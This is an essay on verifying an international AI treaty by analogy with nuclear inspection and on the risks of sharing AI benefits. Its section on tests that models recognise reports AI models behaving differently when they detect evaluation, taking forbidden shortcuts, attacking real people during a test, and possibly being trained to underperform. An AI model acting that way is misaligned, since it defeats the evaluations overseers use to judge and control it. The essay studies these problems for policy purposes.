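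Better evidence would have to come from the chips. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that both Baker and Ansari draw on, each chip regularly records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors repeat selected parts of the run and check whether the resulting fingerprints match those from the chips. To protect secrets, they would do this on a computer that both sides trust.

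Sampling would make such a scheme affordable. If 29,000 of 10 million chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of about 800 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the chips' records are accurate and every chip is on the list, since inspectors could not sample the 100,000 chips missing from it.

A government with a good laboratory could falsify the records by opening a chip and altering it. Ansari argues that this matters less than it seems, because altering thousands of chips would cost too much and leave traces, and inspectors only need to be able to detect tampering, as they can with an IAEA seal. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be worse, since every chip in the production run would carry it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security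 processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's engineers, though they would still need a casing that both trusted.

None of this hardware is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began today, enough chips would have counters sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then, better algorithms may have weakened any compute threshold the counters were meant to enforce.

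### Can the problem be reduced to one of nuclear difficulty?

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more hopeful. Baker goes through the objections that states raised against nuclear inspection and calls a difficulty for AI manageable if some nuclear inspection system faced one at least as great and still worked. States would worry about revealing secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors stand beside missiles whose warheads were under soft covers. States would also worry about cost, but Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. They would lack laws and precedents, but so did the IAEA, which began with research reactors and extended its reach over decades.

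The conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers must first develop ways of checking chips that protect secrets, resist attack and cost little. Governments must also set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend once they have the will. The argument applies only to training that takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only if ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules.

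This argument is persuasive as a reply to people who call AI inspection impossible, but weaker as a forecast, because no single nuclear system overcame all these difficulties. American and Soviet inspectors dealt with extreme secrecy, but they counted large objects at a limited number of sites. The IAEA checks whole national inventories, but mostly in states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors under an AI treaty between great powers would have to check whole national inventories and deal with extreme secrecy.

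Nearly every state agreed to disclose its nuclear sites, so Baker expects that states could accept disclosing their data centres. The strikes on Iran have also made this precedent less reassuring. Israel and the United States would have known about Iran's main sites without the IAEA, but a government asked to register its data centres now has a recent example of declared facilities becoming targets. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on threats against data centres.

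### The missing line

One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run once the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Inspectors can't tell when that has happened by counting chips. Someone has to define the level and measure the model against it.

States have agreed on numerical thresholds for uranium enrichment. These are partly conventional, since the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent, far below the level that bombs generally use. But laboratories in Vienna and Tehran can test the same sample and get the same result, this year or next. AI has no comparable measure, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, what tools they give it and whether they train it further.

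In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using the amount of training compute as the threshold. Developers know this number before training starts, and using it doesn't require anyone to foresee every way a model could be dangerous, which they think capability tests can't do. But compute measures danger only indirectly. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Further training of a finished model can also add abilities that the original lacked, and it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to work cited by Ansari.

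Hatz and a co-author favour if-then commitments, which tie the rule to the danger itself. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a version in which a developer whose model crosses a threshold must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. In its main example, a model crosses the threshold if it could guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. The developer could then release the model only in a form from which determined users could not extract that help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to get them. People can sign whether they expect such models soon or never, because the rule places little burden on developers until a model crosses the threshold.

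The difficulty is then in the tests. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks or, far more often, sets of questions. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Once the leading models pass, only the slow and expensive tests are informative. Karnofsky proposes a safety margin, with limits that begin when tests suggest a model is near the trigger. States would have to agree on that margin too, and a wide one would restrict many harmless models.

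### Tests that the model recognises

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem inspectors don't face when they weigh plutonium. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's internal investigations found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was among the most situationally aware of the company's recent models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests, warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

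A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic's audit, as cheema reports, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic did not say how the choices changed. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one indication. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, in a setting that tempted it to cheat. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when peralice added a line identifying the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

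These results all concern how models behave, while Karnofsky's trigger concerns what they can do. To spoil a test of ability, a model would have to recognise the test and deliberately do badly, and none of these figures measures that. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a treaty that relies on observing good behaviour than against one that relies on measuring ability.

Bad results remain useful in either case. During a UK government test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. A failed test could therefore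 be enough to trigger limits under an if-then treaty, but a pass would not be enough to clear a model.

A government that wanted to avoid the limits could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or submit a weaker one. Inspectors could check the fingerprint of the weights to guard against a substitute, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They would need access to the weights to do this, which might let them leave with a working copy of the model. IAEA inspections don't carry this risk, because an inspector can't take away a working copy of an enrichment plant.

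## Does sharing a dual-use technology spread its dangers and weaken oversight?

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide the reactor, called CIRUS. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, made most of the plutonium in the 1974 device.

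India had promised in 1956 to use the American heavy water only for peaceful purposes. In 1970 Washington warned that it would not accept "peaceful nuclear explosives" as a peaceful purpose, as a State Department cable recounts (Schneider, in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). India went ahead with its test and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. AI has no "weapons-grade" line, so a promise of peaceful use could lead to the same dispute over what the promise means. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on CIRUS as lax, and Canada's regulator had concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert material and pass off the loss as scrap.

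The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States began refusing nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The rest of the group adopted that rule only in 1992, eighteen years after the test.

### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

Political scientists have tried to find out whether India was typical. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used a dataset of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that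 "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states that had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA itself since 1972 were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel and includes the steps that can produce bomb material.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different answer by asking a narrower question. Miller ignored agreements and research reactors and counted only countries with a power reactor running or under construction. Each observation is a country-year, or one country in one year. These are the main comparisons. A reactor under construction counts as an energy programme in every row except the second.

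| Miller's measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
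| Years of a weapons programme in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The top row shows a higher rate of new weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy programmes, but the difference is based on very few events. The percentages work out at 4 new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with an energy programme and 11 in 5,418 without. A rough calculation from those counts puts the ratio of the two rates between about 0.8 and 8 (95 per cent range), so the data are consistent with energy programmes making no difference or being very dangerous.

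Rich industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs, so Miller also ran nine statistical models, six of which adjusted for such differences. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and seven of the nine were negative. In the model that used the broadest definition of an energy programme and adjusted for wealth and industry, such a programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40 per cent, while having an industrial base multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that any effect on such rare events is hard to detect. The study is good evidence that power reactors do not have a large effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

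Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Reactors, foreign contracts and safeguards attract intelligence agencies' attention. However, this attention seems to have made American analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. In the table, they got the programme right about a third of the time in both groups. The table includes only declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

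The other restraint is dependence on imports. Most power reactors use enriched fuel that few countries make, so a state that tries to build a bomb risks its electricity supply. Taiwan began a weapons programme and then an energy programme in the 1970s. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure, most argued for giving way, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both governments gave up their weapons programmes. They also depended on the United States for their defence, so the fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller accepts that such pressure doesn't always work. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them because it had other priorities.

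### How the findings fit together

The studies measure different kinds of help. An agreement to train physicists gives a country knowledge that nobody can take back, whereas a power reactor usually keeps its owner dependent on foreign fuel. India's CIRUS research reactor ran on natural uranium, so Canada and the United States had little left to withhold once it was working. CIRUS would not count as an energy programme under Miller's definition, although India was also building power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor.

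So it's possible that aid in general raised the risk and dependence on imported fuel lowered it again. This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because Fuhrmann also finds a link when looking only at nuclear energy agreements. But many of those agreements never led to the kind of dependence Miller describes.

One objection to Fuhrmann, and to Brown and Kaplow, is that states seek aid because they already want a bomb, in which case the aid itself may have no effect. Some evidence supports this. In five countries (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), work on power reactors began only after the weapons programme had started. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. Miller tried to limit the problem by comparing each year's reactors with the following year's weapons decisions, but governments can want a bomb for much longer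 than a year. Suppliers, however, turn away customers they distrust, which would make aid look safer than it is.

The objection matters less to a supplier than to a statistician, because a state that already wants a bomb is the one a supplier should least want to help, and it won't announce its plans. Sweden's case also shows that wanting a bomb at the start doesn't determine whether a state builds one. By the early 1960s, Sweden's reactors depended on American heavy water, and its planners had concluded that reactors using American enriched fuel would be cheaper. Those came with American inspections, which were an obstacle to building a bomb.

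### The promoter as inspector

Brown and Kaplow's result is especially awkward for the IAEA because the agency provided the aid and was also supposed to catch its misuse. It has separate departments for aid and safeguards, but both answer to the same director general and board of member states.

GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress, found that outsiders had little chance to check the IAEA's aid, although the United States was paying about a quarter of the programme's budget. Between 1998 and 2006, the US Department of Energy and the national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed projects for proliferation risks. For 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent, they had only the project's title. A follow-up, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, notes that the vast majority of the projects had involved no sensitive material or technology, although some aid had gone to countries that worried the United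 States. But reviewers can't tell from a title alone which projects are the exceptions.

The United States had tried a dual mandate at home and abandoned it. From 1954 its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, Congress voted to abolish it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another agency took over research and development. The new regulators could say things that would have been awkward for an agency that also promoted nuclear power. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky warned in the 1970s that nuclear energy offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". In 1980 the commission refused to license a shipment of fuel to India, and President Carter overruled it. Having a separate regulator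 didn't stop the shipment, but it made the president take responsibility for it.

Defenders of the dual mandate reply that promoting nuclear technology persuades countries to admit inspectors. A 1957 National Security Council report predicted that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. Taiwan's decision twenty years later supports this argument. A state with no nuclear industry gains little from being inspected, so an inspectorate that offered it nothing else would have trouble persuading it to join.

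I think this defence works for the bargain as a whole but is weaker for the single agency. Taiwan gave way because the United States could cut off its nuclear fuel, and that threat would have worked no matter who employed the inspectors.

Splitting the two jobs at an international body, though, could reduce support among poorer members, who take part mainly for the aid.

### What a giver can take back

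The nuclear record suggests sorting the forms of AI benefit sharing by how much control the giver keeps. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides them into sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources to develop such systems. Four of the main options compare as follows.

| What the giver shares | What it can withdraw later | What could still go wrong |
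|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments | The recipient spends it on chips or weapons |
| Hosted access to a model | All further use, at once | Users do harm before the provider notices |
| Chips | Future deliveries and support | The recipient uses them for anything they can run |
| Model weights | Nothing | The recipient removes the safeguards and passes the file on |

Of the benefits that could be shared, money spreads dangerous capabilities the least, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Dennis and colleagues discuss one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later made. But the giver may never pay. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that. A government asked to accept permanent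 inspections in return for a share of future profits would have good reason to doubt that it would be paid.

Hosted access is the closest match to Miller's power reactor, because the user depends on continuing supply and the provider can see much of what the user does. Dennis and colleagues make a similar point about rented cloud computing, which a provider can increase, reduce or withdraw. They warn that some forms of sharing are practically impossible to reverse once a capability has spread widely. Published weights are the clearest example, and an AI bargain would have to work alongside the open-weight models already released.

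Several dangers remain even when the weights never leave the provider's machines. A user can get past the provider's filters by disguising a request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Closing the account afterwards doesn't erase what the user has learned, just as physicists keep their knowledge after a training programme ends. Users can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them. A recipient government might use the system to watch its own citizens, which the provider could find hard to distinguish from ordinary police work.

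Renting out computing power gives the provider less control than renting out a model. The customer can load an open-weight model without filters, and the provider sees only that the machine is running. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies classify workloads, but this is meant to spot risky training and would do little about a small job such as running a trained model.

The nuclear statistics are also of limited use here because they describe decisions by governments, which have electricity supplies and foreign trade to lose. Many of the people who might misuse an AI model are criminals or small groups, and the threat of sanctions against their country would hardly deter them. Dependence on a supplier could restrain a state that signed a bargain, but the supplier would still have to police millions of individual users.

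### Safety for the giver, dependence for the recipient

The features that make hosted access safer for the supplier make it less attractive to the recipient. Many governments want to develop AI themselves, partly to avoid depending on a foreign company, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. For suppliers, the pressure on Taiwan was a success for nonproliferation, but a government considering an AI bargain might see it as a reason to ask for chips and weights instead of hosted access. A treaty could limit the grounds on which a supplier may cut off access, but each limit would reduce the supplier's leverage.

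*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, tries to reconcile sharing with safety. It proposes three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building local capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Benefit sharing here includes safety, whereas in Chips for Peace safety is a separate commitment that benefit sharing gives countries a reason to accept. Including safety is attractive for countries that would suffer from AI-enabled attacks and have few resources to respond. But the last two pillars still conflict, because local capacity includes the skill to modify a model, and someone with that skill can also remove its safeguards.

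Some kinds of help largely avoid the problem. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications aimed at development goals, such as health and farming. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023, so even free access to the best model would not reach most people there. A tool that identifies crop diseases carries little risk, like most of the IAEA's aid projects. But such help may not be enough to secure a serious promise, because a government that could build a dangerous model would probably want more in exchange for not building it.

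### A promoter and a regulator in one department

The United States may be about to give its Commerce Department a dual mandate to promote and regulate AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and applications. The department also runs the export controls on AI chips. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

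The conflict of interest would differ among the three proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have fewer routine chances to hold up an export. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the department would be deciding whether to allow products that it was also helping to sell abroad. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Those powers would be hard to use against a company whose sales the department counted as a success.

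Commerce is a practical choice because it already deals with chipmakers and AI developers and controls the licences that a bargain would have to offer. A regulator outside Commerce would have to ask it to stop a shipment when a buyer broke its promises. But competition with China makes choosing Commerce riskier. Some studies that Miller cites find that rivalry among nuclear suppliers weakened the conditions they attached to exports, and a department that measures itself by market share would be tempted to do the same.

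Commerce could avoid repeating the Atomic Energy Commission's problem by keeping the regulator and the export promoters in separate bureaus, though both would still answer to the same secretary. Much would depend on whether the secretary could overrule a decision to block a model, and whether the regulator could publish its reasons before being overruled.
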